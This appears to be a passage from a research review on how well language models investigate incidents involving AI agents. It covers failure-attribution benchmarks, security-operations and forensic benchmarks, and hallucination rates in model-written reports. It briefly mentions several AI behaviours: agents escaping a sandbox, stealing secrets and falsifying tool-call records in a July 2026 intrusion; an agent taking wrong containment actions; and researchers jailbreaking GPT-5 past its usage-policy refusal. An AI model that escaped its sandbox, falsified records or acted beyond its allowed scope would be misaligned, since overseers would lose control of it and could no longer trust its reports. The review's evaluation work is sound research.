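*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports another explanation. In one part of Who&When Pro, made up of 311 runs by an agent that plays text games, a simple classifier picked the faulty step every time. It looked at each step in isolation, so it cannot have checked whether the step was a mistake in context. In nearly all of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stops at the planted error, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7 percent of the time without using what the reasoning says. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which were not trained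 on the test, scored between 56 and 59 percent.

Models trained on these runs learned the shortcut. They scored almost 100 percent, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Three models with no training on the test lost at most nine points after the same change. Xu and Gao's tests can't rule out that some faulty steps state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader needs no context to spot it.

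RecordRoute's results also suggest that it relies on cues. It still found 86.8 percent of the planted errors after Duan and colleagues masked the words that carry the content. When they tested it on agent systems it had not seen in training, it was right in 49 percent of runs overall, no better than always naming the last step. An investigator who chose a tool for its 90.9 percent score could therefore get much worse results on logs from an unfamiliar agent.

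*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes Who&When Pro's single-agent runs on the grounds that attribution on them is nearly saturated. But the text-game runs are single-agent, and the scores of 56 to 59 percent on them suggest that general-purpose models still have plenty of room to improve.

Natural failures are a better guide for incident work than planted ones, and general-purpose models look relatively stronger on them. In a set of 163 failures that Xu and Gao examined, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only one turn at a time both scored 50.3 percent. On the 55 natural failures, GPT-4.1 scored 54.5 percent and the classifier 20 percent, but the classifier scored higher on the planted ones.

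The choice of measure can be just as misleading. On another test, where several agents may be at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2 percent on a measure combining precision and recall, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50 percent. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7 percent of cases, compared with 1.5 percent for blaming every agent.

### When the experts disagree

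Some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable answers that differ from the official one. The experts who labeled Who&When were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled them by discussion. *CodeTracer* (2026) had annotators work backwards from the failed test to the mistake behind it. Two people labeled a sample separately, and their Cohen's kappa for the critical step was 0.73. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement, so 0.73 is good but leaves a fair number of disputed cases.

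*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the low scores in earlier work to the assumption that each failure has one correct explanation, rather than to weak models. This is persuasive for broad questions such as what caused the July intrusion, where the answer could be the flaw that let the agents out of their sandbox, the open service they took over, or the secrets that a worker returned. It is less persuasive for narrow questions that have one right answer, such as which log entry first exposed a particular password. Scores for finding a single decisive error are therefore a poor guide to how well a model would answer these narrow questions.

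### Checking transcript scanners against people

Investigators often need to know how common a behavior was across thousands of transcripts, as Wijk and colleagues did in their sweeps. They can use a transcript scanner, which is a language model that checks each transcript, or each message in it, for a given behavior.

The UK AI Security Institute studied 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity exercises and used GPT-4.1 to scan a subset of them. The scanner checked one message at a time for a particular statement, such as a refusal. Scanning whole transcripts had given less reliable results. Checking 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30, or roughly 33 pence per transcript.

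The institute's staff checked some of the scanner's positive and negative results but did not measure its error rate. They acknowledge that statistical validation would have been better. The scanner read only the agents' commentary, not their tool calls or reasoning, so it would have missed a destructive command that an agent issued without comment. A simpler text search produced the firmest result, finding one fixed sentence of refusal in 30 percent of one model's transcripts.

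When a behavior is rare, most of a scanner's hits can be false alarms. For example, if one message in a hundred shows the behavior, and a scanner detects 95 percent of those messages but also flags 5 percent of the others, only about 16 percent of the flagged messages are genuine. In one sweep by Wijk and colleagues, three to six of the ten hits were genuine, which fits this pattern, though ten hits are too few to estimate a rate.

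Deshpande and colleagues provide one of the few numerical comparisons with human judgment. The models in their test listed the errors in each log and also gave it overall scores, which the researchers compared with people's scores. On logs of research tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Yet it got both the location and type of an error right only 4.7 percent of the time. Other models' correlations ranged from below zero to 0.82, depending on the model and the kind of task. A model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people decide which logs to read first, but its account of what went wrong would usually be incorrect.

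## Benchmarks of models investigating security incidents

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Its analysts sort through automatic alerts, many of them false alarms, and investigate the ones that seem genuine.

To test models on this work, researchers stage an attack or reuse a recorded one, keep the evidence, and write questions with known answers, such as which account ran a malicious file. An agent running on the model searches the evidence, and the researchers compare its answers with the known ones. These benchmarks contain far more evidence than the short agent logs in the banking test, but most of it is telemetry from affected machines, so the scores only indirectly indicate how well models read logs of agents' actions.

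### SIABench

Jajodia and colleagues built SIABench from 25 scenarios on three websites where junior analysts train. The scenarios contain 229 questions: 87 on network captures, 60 on memory dumps and disk images, 46 on malicious files, and 36 on other evidence such as phishing emails and server logs. The agent works on a Linux machine with forensic tools. It takes the questions one at a time, running commands and summarizing their output before it answers. A Gemini model then grades the answers. GPT-5 rejected the tasks as violations of its usage policy until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions.

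Many of the original questions gave away part of the answer, so the researchers removed wording that presumed an event had happened (as in the port-scan question described earlier), the names of specific technologies, and the number of items to find. They also dropped questions that required outside knowledge, such as the name of a ransomware family.

Rewording the questions could raise or lower a model's score. When the port-scan question presumed a scan, GPT-4o mini looked at total traffic and named the wrong machine. When asked first whether there had been a scan, it counted connections to each port and named the right one. In another scenario, the original question asked for the address of a PHP file that the attacker had visited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for "php" and found it. When the reworded question left out the file type, the model searched for programs and archives instead,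 then gave up. The reworded question is closer to a real investigation, where nobody tells the analyst which file type to look for.

The table shows results for four of the eleven models. Apart from the count of solved scenarios, the figures are the average percentage of questions answered correctly in each scenario.

| Model | Scenarios fully solved | All | Easy | Medium | Hard | Memory | Malware | Network | Other |
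|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 25 | 82 | 88 | 81 | 58 | 79 | 74 | 88 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 25 | 81 | 89 | 80 | 53 | 76 | 76 | 88 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 25 | 58 | 71 | 51 | 30 | 57 | 59 | 51 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1 of 25 | 49 | 62 | 40 | 30 | 44 | 53 | 48 | 55 |

The other seven models scored between 7 percent (Llama 3.1 8B) and 71 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). All eleven date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores probably understate what models could do by late 2026.

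The "hard" column covers only three scenarios with 37 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all ten questions correctly in one scenario but only five of fifteen in another, where the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet got eight right. The figures for particular attack stages are also approximate. On questions about stolen credentials, the stage most similar to listing the credentials an agent touched, GPT-5 scored 86 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64 percent. Those percentages fit 14 questions, but the paper lists 11.

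The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completely solved only eight of the 25 scenarios. Each scenario has about nine questions, so a model that answered 82 percent of questions correctly, with independent errors, would completely solve about four scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were therefore concentrated in certain scenarios, partly because questions depend on each other. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from a network capture also fails the later questions about that PDF.

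### Wrong answers and abandoned questions

Jajodia and colleagues sorted failures into wrong answers, questions the model gave up on, and questions where it used up its allowed rounds. They traced these to wrong commands, endless repetition, invented answers, shallow investigation and earlier failures. Llama 3.1 8B ran out of rounds on 63 percent of the questions, often by rerunning the same command. The weaker models produced most of the invented answers.

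| Model | Gave up | Wrong answer | Ran out of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.4% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 11.5% | 5.2% |

A wrong answer is worse for investigators than an unanswered question because it looks like a finding. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o mostly by leaving fewer questions unanswered. It answered only about four percentage points fewer of all questions wrongly, and about 16 percent of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 26 percent for GPT-4o. An accuracy score that treats both kinds of failure alike overstates how much the answers improved.

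The design of the agent also affected the scores. GPT-5 scored 88 percent on network evidence when it received the questions one at a time and 75 percent when it received them all at once. Without summaries of tool output, GPT-4o ran out of context in 11 of the 25 scenarios. GPT-5 had a larger context window and never ran out, but it still scored higher on memory dumps with summaries (76 percent) than without them (65 percent). On malicious files, where there was less to read, it did slightly better without summaries. Summarizing bulky tool output may therefore still help models with a large context window, even though summaries lose details.

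The 135 alert-triage cases are simpler. The model receives an alert and a segment of network traffic, and has to decide whether the alert is genuine. Of the four models tested, GPT-5 was right on 132 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 127, DeepSeek-Reasoner on 119 and GPT-4o mini on 93. All three of GPT-5's errors were real attacks that it dismissed. The cases came from two public collections of network traffic, one from 2017. Of the 135 alerts, 55 were genuine, a far higher share than most security teams see.

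### Whether the models had seen the answers

Solutions to all 25 SIABench scenarios are public, and a model may have been trained on them. To make recall less likely, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, replaced the names of companies and people with general terms, and gave evidence files neutral names such as "capture.pcap". They did not change the files' contents, so an address in a network capture still matches the one in a published solution.

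As a stronger test, Jajodia and colleagues used challenges published after the models' training data ended. On seven newer network challenges with 68 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60 percent correctly and GPT-4o answered 37 percent. On four even newer challenges with 20 questions, GPT-5 answered 17 correctly and GPT-4o answered 15.

The researchers took the similar ranking of the models as a sign that contamination had little influence. But a ranking can stay the same even if every model benefits from memorized answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had averaged 69 percent and GPT-4o 51 percent on SIABench's network scenarios. Both did worse on the new challenges, even though the researchers left the leading wording of those questions unchanged. The new challenges may simply have been harder. The results support SIABench's ranking of the models better than its absolute scores. The researchers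 left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they had too few challenges published after its training data ended in July 2025.

### Searching a company's logs

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a longer search. The researchers simulated eight attacks on a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The logs fill 57 database tables, with an average of about 365,000 rows per incident. The agent starts without knowing how the tables are laid out and has up to 25 steps to explore them with SQL, a language for querying databases.

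The researchers generated the questions from a graph that connects alerts with the accounts, addresses and files that appear in them. For each question, they picked two alerts and had a model write a question that described the first and asked for something connected to the second, so the agent had to find a path between them. This produced 7,542 questions, 589 of which form the test set.

A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer can still earn credit if it contains the result of an earlier step in the reference solution. Let c₁ be 1 if the answer contains the result of the step just before the last, and 0 otherwise, let c₂ do the same for the step before that, and so on:

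score for a wrong answer = 0.4c₁ + 0.4²c₂ + 0.4³c₃ + …

A wrong answer that contains the results of the two preceding steps therefore scores 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, 0.606, which includes this partial credit and so isn't the share of questions it answered correctly. GPT-5.1 scored 0.582, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.487, o3 0.456 and GPT-4o 0.293. The best score roughly doubled in the 18 months between the releases of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, both of which are now old models.

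GPT-4o also reached about 0.62 when the researchers let it try each question up to ten times and kept its best attempt. They could pick the best attempt only because they knew the answers. An investigator with ten different accounts of an incident would have to work out which one was right.

Wu and colleagues consider it unlikely that models had seen their questions in training, because the benchmark was new. That argument is weaker for newer models, because the benchmark has been public since 2025.

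### A right answer from the wrong alert

One of the paper's own examples shows how a correct score can hide a faulty investigation. The question describes a sign-in from an anonymous internet address and asks for the security identifier of the account involved in a suspicious inbox rule. Attackers use such rules to hide or forward a victim's email, and a security identifier is the code by which Windows recognizes an account. GPT-4o proceeded as follows:

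1. It found the sign-in and the ID of the user who had made it.
2. It looked up emails sent to that user and picked one of them.
3. It searched for alerts connected with that email and found one.
4. It read the alert, which was about a click on a potentially malicious link.
5. It copied an account identifier from the evidence for that alert and submitted it as the account involved in the inbox rule.

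The answer scored 1 because the identifier was correct. In the terms of the banking test, though, the finding was true but unsupported, because GPT-4o never looked at the alert about the inbox rule. Its answer relied on the same account being involved in both events, which happened to be true in this incident. If the attacker had created the rule from a second stolen account, the same steps would have led to an equally confident but wrong answer.

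Wu and colleagues present the example as evidence that an agent can reach the answer by more than one route, which is a fair reason not to require a particular sequence of queries. But a scorer could accept any route and still require the agent to cite a record that mentions the inbox rule, a requirement GPT-4o's answer would not have met.

Other results suggest that this may not be an isolated case. The average score rose from 0.237 on questions with five-step reference paths to 0.328 on those with seven-step paths, although longer paths should make questions harder. The researchers suspect that the agents found shortcuts missing from the graph, but only 31 questions had seven-step paths.

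The scorer, a GPT-4o model, also accepts an answer with two identifiers if one of them is correct. Security experts told the researchers that narrowing the possibilities to two is useful. That is true for a person who will check both, but a report that named two accounts as compromised when only one was would have a precision of 50 percent. The researchers checked 163 of the scorer's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them, which confirms that the scorer applied the rules as intended. The check did not test whether the evidence supported the answers.

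### Multiple choice and raw records

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, has 609 questions about malware and 588 about published threat reports. Each question is multiple choice, often with several correct options. A model gets no partial credit, so it scores zero on a question if it misses one correct option or selects a wrong one.

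For the malware questions, the model reads a record of what a malicious program did in an isolated test environment. The tested models correctly answered 23 to 34 percent of the malware questions and 43 to 53 percent of the questions about threat reports. Random guessing would score below 2 percent on either part. Reasoning before answering improved scores less than it does in mathematics or programming. Microsoft's researchers later found a bug in the code for the malware questions, and Deason and colleagues corrected the results in October 2025. These scores are also out of date, because they don't include GPT-5 or Claude 4.

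Llama models wrote most of the questions, which people then checked and edited. Deason and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favored Llama models, and that multiple choice is less realistic than a free answer. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) similarly criticizes multiple-choice questions for not requiring a model to extract evidence from raw records. In its own test, models read 51 days of simulated company records without a list of possible answers.

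System audit logs resemble agent action logs more closely. Audit logs record which programs ran, which files they used and which connections they made. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models from 2025 on 51 scenarios from such logs, 15 of which contained no attack. The models had to recognize attacks, then find stolen data, movement between machines, and changes that let an attacker return.

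The models raised many false alarms. In scenarios from an existing US military research dataset, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both recognized all five attacks, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 of 145 harmless log sections, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. At detecting movement between machines, the most successful model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 7 of 19 instances and reported 30 false ones. Four out of five movements it reported were therefore false, even though the 30 errors made up only 0.05 percent of all the log lines.

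Alarming names often led models to make false reports. Four or more models made the same 19 false reports, and their explanations for 18 of these relied heavily on names. For example, two models treated the name of a harmless scheduled task, "clear_logs", as evidence that somebody was destroying records. The reverse happened in the METR and Redwood investigation, where an analysis agent failed to flag a malicious change because it gave too much weight to the change's harmless label and too little to what the change did.

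Most of the false alarms, about 350, came from only one or two models each, so Anand and colleagues suggest combining several models. The two models in the banking test often made the same mistake, probably because both were filling the same gap, but the false alarms here came from thousands of unrelated log lines. Agreement between models could therefore help filter out false alarms even if it isn't good evidence for a particular conclusion.

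Results also depended on how many log lines the model read at a time. In one set of scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five data thefts when it read 400 lines at a time, but only two when it read 200, 800 or 1,600. Anand and colleagues describe performance across these sizes as fairly stable, which is true of most tasks but not this one. They also improved their prompts after studying false alarms in some of the test scenarios, so part of the improvement may be specific to this benchmark.

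### Triage, investigation and response in 2026

Other benchmarks from 2026 suggest that models are better at confirming an alert than at the steps that follow. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent identified 97.1 percent of 475 real attacks and dismissed 73.4 percent of 319 false alarms. The paper gives typical rates for experienced analysts of 85 to 90 percent for identifying attacks and 70 to 80 percent for dismissing false alarms, but these come from general operational data, not from analysts working on the same cases. The agent did worst on attacks in which somebody ran a malicious file, probably because the available logs contained little about activity inside individual machines.

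*SecRespond* (2026) covers 23 models and 280 scored checkpoints in ten simulated networks. The models reliably found problems that had triggered an alert, but struggled to look for others and to repair all the damage.

*OpenSec* (2026) tests agents that can also take actions such as containing an attack. GPT-5.2 correctly identified the real threat, but it took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5 percent of its 40 test episodes. Only 37.5 percent of its containment actions followed a check of trusted evidence about the target. A benchmark that scored only the identification would have missed this problem. Investigators could avoid it by having the analysis model list the credentials to revoke and having a person or a separate script revoke them.

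### Analysts with and without a model

In practice, people use these models as assistants, so it is more useful to compare analysts who have a model with analysts who don't. Microsoft ran a randomized trial of its own product, Security Copilot, with 149 novice analysts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that those who used it worked about 26 percent faster and were 7 percent more accurate. The participants knew whether they had the assistant, which could have affected their effort, and the assistant ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

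Experienced analysts may benefit less. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites one trial as finding that analysts worked 22 to 26 percent faster with a model, but that experts were about 26 percent slower on a response task. The paper also notes that such studies don't separately measure the time people spend correcting a model's mistakes. Correction time matters more in a reconstruction than in routine triage, because an error can affect every later finding.

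More guidance from an AI tool does not always make analysts more accurate. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a controlled study of a tool that directs analysts to the relevant features of an alert. People classified 65.4 percent of alerts correctly without the tool, 86.5 percent when it gave guidance once, and 65.4 percent when it gave guidance repeatedly. The percentages imply only about 13 judgments for each type of alert in each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

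*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) examined written summaries, which are closer to a reconstruction, in a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. It found that summaries a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the analysts needed less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent.

### How far the results apply to agent action logs

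The table compares the benchmarks with the records of the July 2026 intrusion.

| Feature | Benchmarks | July 2026 records |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 365,000 database rows per incident in ExCyTIn-Bench; 13 to 10,950 condensed lines per scenario in Anand and colleagues' test | 17,613 actions in Hugging Face's log; about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI, many of several million tokens |
| Repetition | Condensing reduced one log from 1.78 million lines to 3,189 | About 2.8 actions per cluster |
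| Speed | Up to about 10,000 raw log lines a second | About five actions a minute on the busiest day |
| Failed actions | Most questions concern attack steps that took place | Most actions failed |
| Question | Given in advance, with a known answer | Partly unknown at the start |

The benchmark databases have more rows than Hugging Face's log had actions, but a database row contains a few fixed fields, while an agent's action may contain a whole script and its output. Selecting relevant records with a query also works better on telemetry than on agent logs. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran targeted queries on alerts, network traffic and login records before a model read the results, and found this filtering essential to their system. By contrast, a plain search of Hugging Face's encrypted log missed most of the secrets.

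Repetition in telemetry is also easier to remove, since a script can merge the hundreds of nearly identical lines that one file operation can produce. Merging an agent's repeated attempts takes judgment, because the agent may use a different command each time. The figures for Hugging Face's clusters and the condensed logs measure different things, but a reduction to about a third helps a reader much less than a reduction to less than a five-hundredth.

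Agents' speed is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because each action is a whole command, while a line of telemetry records only a small part of what a command did. Many agents working in parallel are a bigger obstacle, because a model has to connect one agent's theft of a key with another agent's use of it. Each ExCyTIn-Bench incident, by contrast, is a single staged attack.

The share of failed actions changes the investigator's task. In telemetry, the investigator mainly has to find a few malicious events among many harmless ones, and the false alarms in Anand and colleagues' test are errors of this kind. Nearly every entry in an attacking agent's log belongs to the attack, so the investigator has to determine which actions succeeded. A model that is good at recognizing suspicious activity could still count every failed attempt as damage, and most of these benchmark scores would not show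 that mistake.

Telemetry databases also contain alerts, so part of the investigation is already done. GPT-4o scored 0.459 when Wu and colleagues gave it only the alert tables, 0.260 with alerts and raw logs, and 0.213 with raw logs alone. An agent action log has no alerts, so the score for raw logs alone is probably the most relevant. But an agent action log contains readable commands and often written reasoning, which should make it easier to follow than raw system records.

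The largest difference between these benchmarks and a real investigation is that the benchmarks supply the question. ExCyTIn-Bench questions often give the time of an event, which narrows the agent's search. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason GPT-4o's score dropped only slightly when it had to search all 44 days of logs instead of the logs from one incident. Jajodia and colleagues acknowledge that even their reworded questions guide the model and that their test doesn't capture experts' open-ended exploration. High benchmark scores are therefore good evidence that a model can help with narrow questions, such as which account ran a given command, but weak evidence that it will find something nobody asked about, such as the falsified tool-call records in the METR and Redwood investigation.

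## Forensic studies of timelines and invented evidence

Digital forensics researchers work with evidence from computers, phones and other devices, often for use in court. Several have asked models to produce a timeline or a complete report instead of answering set questions, which gives the models more room to invent events. None of the evidence came from an AI agent's action log, but these studies include some of the few measured rates of hallucination in investigative work and help explain why models hallucinate.

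*ChatGPT for digital forensic investigation* (Scanlon, Breitinger and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of ChatGPT on tasks such as identifying traces on a device, searching for evidence and spotting anomalies in logs. According to *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset* (Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon, 2025), ChatGPT showed promise for low-risk work but was sometimes wrong. *Scout* (Murtuza, 2025) reports that the 2023 paper suggested having ChatGPT write search patterns and scripts, with a person proofreading the output. The models of 2023 are obsolete, but later results support that advice.

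### A timeline with known answers

Earlier research consisted mostly of examples and case studies, so Studiawan and colleagues set out to make results measurable. They staged a short session on a Windows 11 virtual machine and recorded it on video and in written notes. In it, a user downloaded and installed Firefox, searched Google for SQL injection (a way of attacking databases), opened a tutorial about it and shut the machine down. The researchers then ran Plaso, a program that collects the timestamped traces of activity on a disk into one timeline, and gave about 2,000 lines of this timeline to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o.

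ChatGPT had to find lines containing specific terms, flag suspicious events, and combine low-level traces into meaningful events such as a web visit or a file download. The researchers got the correct answers for the first task by running the searches themselves, for the second by matching seven events to lines in the timeline by hand, and for the third by running a program called dftpl and checking its output. ChatGPT did each task with and without extra help. Each score is the average of four measures of text overlap and ranges from 0 to 1.

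| Task | Extra help | Score without help | Score with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find specific terms | The equivalent search command | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Flag suspicious events | The seven events and their keywords | 0.127 | 0.984 |
| Summarize one type of event | The dftpl program | 0.134 | 1.000 |
| Summarize all types of event | The dftpl program | 0.106 | 0.775 |

The perfect score means less than it seems to. dftpl had produced the ground truth, and with help ChatGPT ran dftpl on the same timeline. Studiawan and colleagues acknowledge that this tests whether the model can operate a forensic program, not whether it can interpret events. In the search task, too, ChatGPT wrote a Python script instead of picking out the lines by reading them. (The paper's text reports a perfect score for this task with help, which contradicts its table.)

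The low scores are also hard to interpret. Without the keyword list, ChatGPT searched for words such as "wipe", "malware" and "unauthorized". Those are sensible guesses about an intrusion, but the session was mostly ordinary browsing. The score of 0.127 partly measures how badly ChatGPT guessed the researchers' own list of what counted as suspicious.

The test was also small because the full timeline was too long for ChatGPT, which often failed on files of 10 MB or more, although OpenAI advertised a limit of about 50 MB. Newer models can read far more than 2,000 lines at once. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT did worse than fixed rules or search patterns used by a human investigator.

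### What text-overlap scores miss

Studiawan and colleagues used BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, which comes from automatic summarization. Both compare a model's text with a reference text, and a program can calculate them without human judgment. BLEU is based on precision. Let p₁ be the share of single words in the model's text that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. With equal weights:

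BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference, and equals 1 if the lengths are the same. ROUGE measures recall. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's single words that the model reproduced, and ROUGE-2 is the share of its two-word sequences. ROUGE-L is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, divided by the length of the reference.

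None of these formulas gives a timestamp more weight than any other word. Suppose the reference is "The agent copied the database password to an outside server at 02:14". The table shows the scores for two possible model outputs, ignoring capitalization and counting the time as one word.

| Model output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copied the database password to an outside server at 20:14 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
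| At 02:14 the agent sent the DB credential to an external host | 0 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The first output gets the time wrong by 18 hours but still matches 11 of 12 words, 10 of 11 two-word sequences, 9 of 10 three-word sequences and 8 of 9 four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 8/12, and its fourth root is 0.90. The second output has the right time and nearly the same meaning, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero.

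Formatting affected the real scores in the same way. ChatGPT lost points for extra spaces, missing commas, and writing four backslashes where the reference had two. Its score for summarizing all types of event fell to 0.775 because it listed correct events in a different order. That order would be a fault in a finished timeline, but a script could fix it by sorting the timestamps. A wrong timestamp is much harder to fix, yet it lowers the score less.

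Studiawan and colleagues knew that the scores ignore meaning and were adding BERTScore, which gives credit for words with similar meanings. This should help with the second output above, but probably not with the first, because BERTScore is likely to treat two different times of day as similar. The reference summaries already had separate fields for the time, type and source of each event, so a better solution would have been a script that compared the fields directly and counted missing events, invented events and wrong times.

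### Files that were not on the disk

*DFIR-Metric* (Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues, 2025) gives models tasks whose answers a program can mark, rather than scoring them by text overlap. The benchmark has 700 multiple-choice questions, 150 puzzles about logs, encryption and other evidence, and about 500 searches of disk images based on tests that the US standards agency NIST designed for forensic software.

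The models did much better on multiple-choice questions about forensics than on the puzzles. GPT-4.1 averaged 92.8 percent on the multiple-choice questions but solved only 47 of the 150 puzzles and got the rest wrong. GPT-4o solved 46 and skipped 18. Every model finished with a negative score on the puzzles. A correct answer earned one point, a skipped puzzle earned none and a wrong answer lost two, so answering raised a model's expected score only if it had more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

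For the disk searches, each model had to write a Python script that found a given string in the image and listed the files containing it, including deleted ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed five searches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed one each, and the other six models completed none. Cherif and colleagues read the scripts and found that models sometimes referred to files and paths that were not on the image, or to commands and software libraries that do not exist, but they did not count how often this happened.

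These inventions were easy to notice because they made the scripts crash, whereas an invented file in a written report causes no error message. Having a model write a search script therefore makes the search repeatable and also exposes some of the model's false assumptions, because they cause errors when the script runs.

The tiny success rates are not a reliable estimate of what models can do now, because Cherif and colleagues tested no reasoning models and all the models they tested have since been replaced. Many scripts failed because of simple syntax errors, which an agent that can run its own code would often fix. A misplaced bracket in the output could also invalidate a correct answer.

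Murtuza's Scout reads network captures, emails, documents and other files, and suggests which ones an investigator should look at first. Murtuza withheld its accuracy figures, saying that models give different results on different runs. Such variation is a reason to repeat a test, as Cherif and colleagues did by asking every multiple-choice question three times. GPT-4.1 answered 89.3 percent of the questions correctly all three times, only slightly below its average accuracy. Murtuza reports that smaller models were often wrong and added invented information, but gives no counts. In one printed example, the ranges of network packets that Scout gave for queries and responses overlapped by two packets.

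### Evidence extracted from a phone

Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) report counts for a full extraction in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*. The preprint appeared in February 2026, but the paper dates from a 2025 conference and the model was GPT-4, so the results are older than the preprint date suggests. The evidence was a 13 GB copy of a Samsung phone from a public forensics competition with published solutions. The fictional case concerned car theft, and the phone held 2,864 databases.

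A script converted the databases into rows of text and gave each row an identifier. Each identifier was part of a hash of the device, file path and database name, followed by the table name and row number. GPT-4 read 2,000 rows and extracted names, addresses, times, searches and similar items, with a confidence score from 1 to 10 for each. The researchers merged items that shared an identifier and linked related ones in a graph.

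| Stage | Total | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted items | 42 | 40 | 95% |
| Merged records | 26 | 24 | 92% |
| Links between items | 72 | 68 | 94% |

These precision figures are good, but the reported recall of 100 percent is an assumption. Khatiwala and colleagues set the number of missed items to zero in the formula and do not describe looking for missed items. They also gave GPT-4 only every sixth row, so it could not have found evidence that was only in the skipped rows.

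The count of correct links may also be too high. One of the four rejected links connected Twitter with the time 02:29:19 on 25 June 2021, and it was rejected because the metadata did not establish which app the time belonged to. Yet the paper gives a Twitter interaction at the same time as an example of a different kind of link, and counts all five links of that kind as valid.

### Complete reports, checked claim by claim

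The most detailed recent measurement comes from *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* by Das, Ahmed and colleagues (October 2026). They had three models write reports about two phones, then split the reports into 612 claims and compared each claim with the evidence. They instructed the models to use only the supplied evidence, cite it, avoid unsupported interpretation, and say when the evidence was insufficient.

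For the first case, a public Android 13 dataset, the models received 2,192 records that people had already reviewed. All three models included all 27 facts that the researchers had decided a report should contain.

| Model | Claims | Supported | Unsupported or contradicted | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 202 | 175 (87%) | 26 (13%) | 145 of 189 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 203 | 156 (77%) | 46 (23%) | 168 of 189 |
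| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 85 (60%) | 56 (39%) | 0 of 135 |

Recall was therefore perfect, but almost a quarter of the claims lacked support. A reviewer who checked only that the important facts were present would have passed all three reports. None of Llama's citations were valid, even for claims that the evidence supported. Das and colleagues note that an invalid citation can be a real record with a badly written identifier or a record that isn't in the evidence at all, but they don't say which was more common. An investigator could fix badly written identifiers with a script, but would have nothing to check a claim against if the cited record isn't in the evidence.

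The second case was a stress test in which the models received 65 records from an LG phone. Under the test's rules, none of the records justified a forensic finding, and a correct report would have said so. The models instead made 48 substantive claims, of which 38 were unsupported and one was contradicted. In many of these claims, the models treated technical records as evidence about a person, although a file or timestamp alone cannot establish who used the phone or why.

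Across both cases, 28 percent of the substantive claims were unsupported or contradicted. The 23 percent from the first case is a better guide, because the second case was deliberately extreme. But the second case resembles an investigation of an agent that did no damage, and its result suggests that a model asked for a report may include findings even when there is nothing to report.

Of the 167 faulty claims, four contradicted the evidence and the other 163 asserted more than it showed. Checking only for conflicts between the report and the records would have missed almost all of them, so a reviewer has to look for the record that establishes each claim.

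These rates come from one report per model and case, and none of the three models was among the strongest available in October 2026. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024. The labels also involved judgment. Two rounds of labeling agreed on 494 of the 612 claims, and the researchers settled the other 118 (19 percent) by discussing the evidence. Every reviewer was also an author on the paper. Stricter or more lenient reviewers could have moved the rates by several percentage points, though hardly to zero.

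### Where the wrong entries come from

Several of the errors in the phone study came from missing records. When nothing in a row showed which app a timestamp belonged to, GPT-4 named one anyway. It also linked an email address to a Twitter account because the two appeared together, though no log confirmed the connection. If a tool result in an agent's log were deleted or truncated, a model could make the same mistake by attaching an output to the nearest plausible command.

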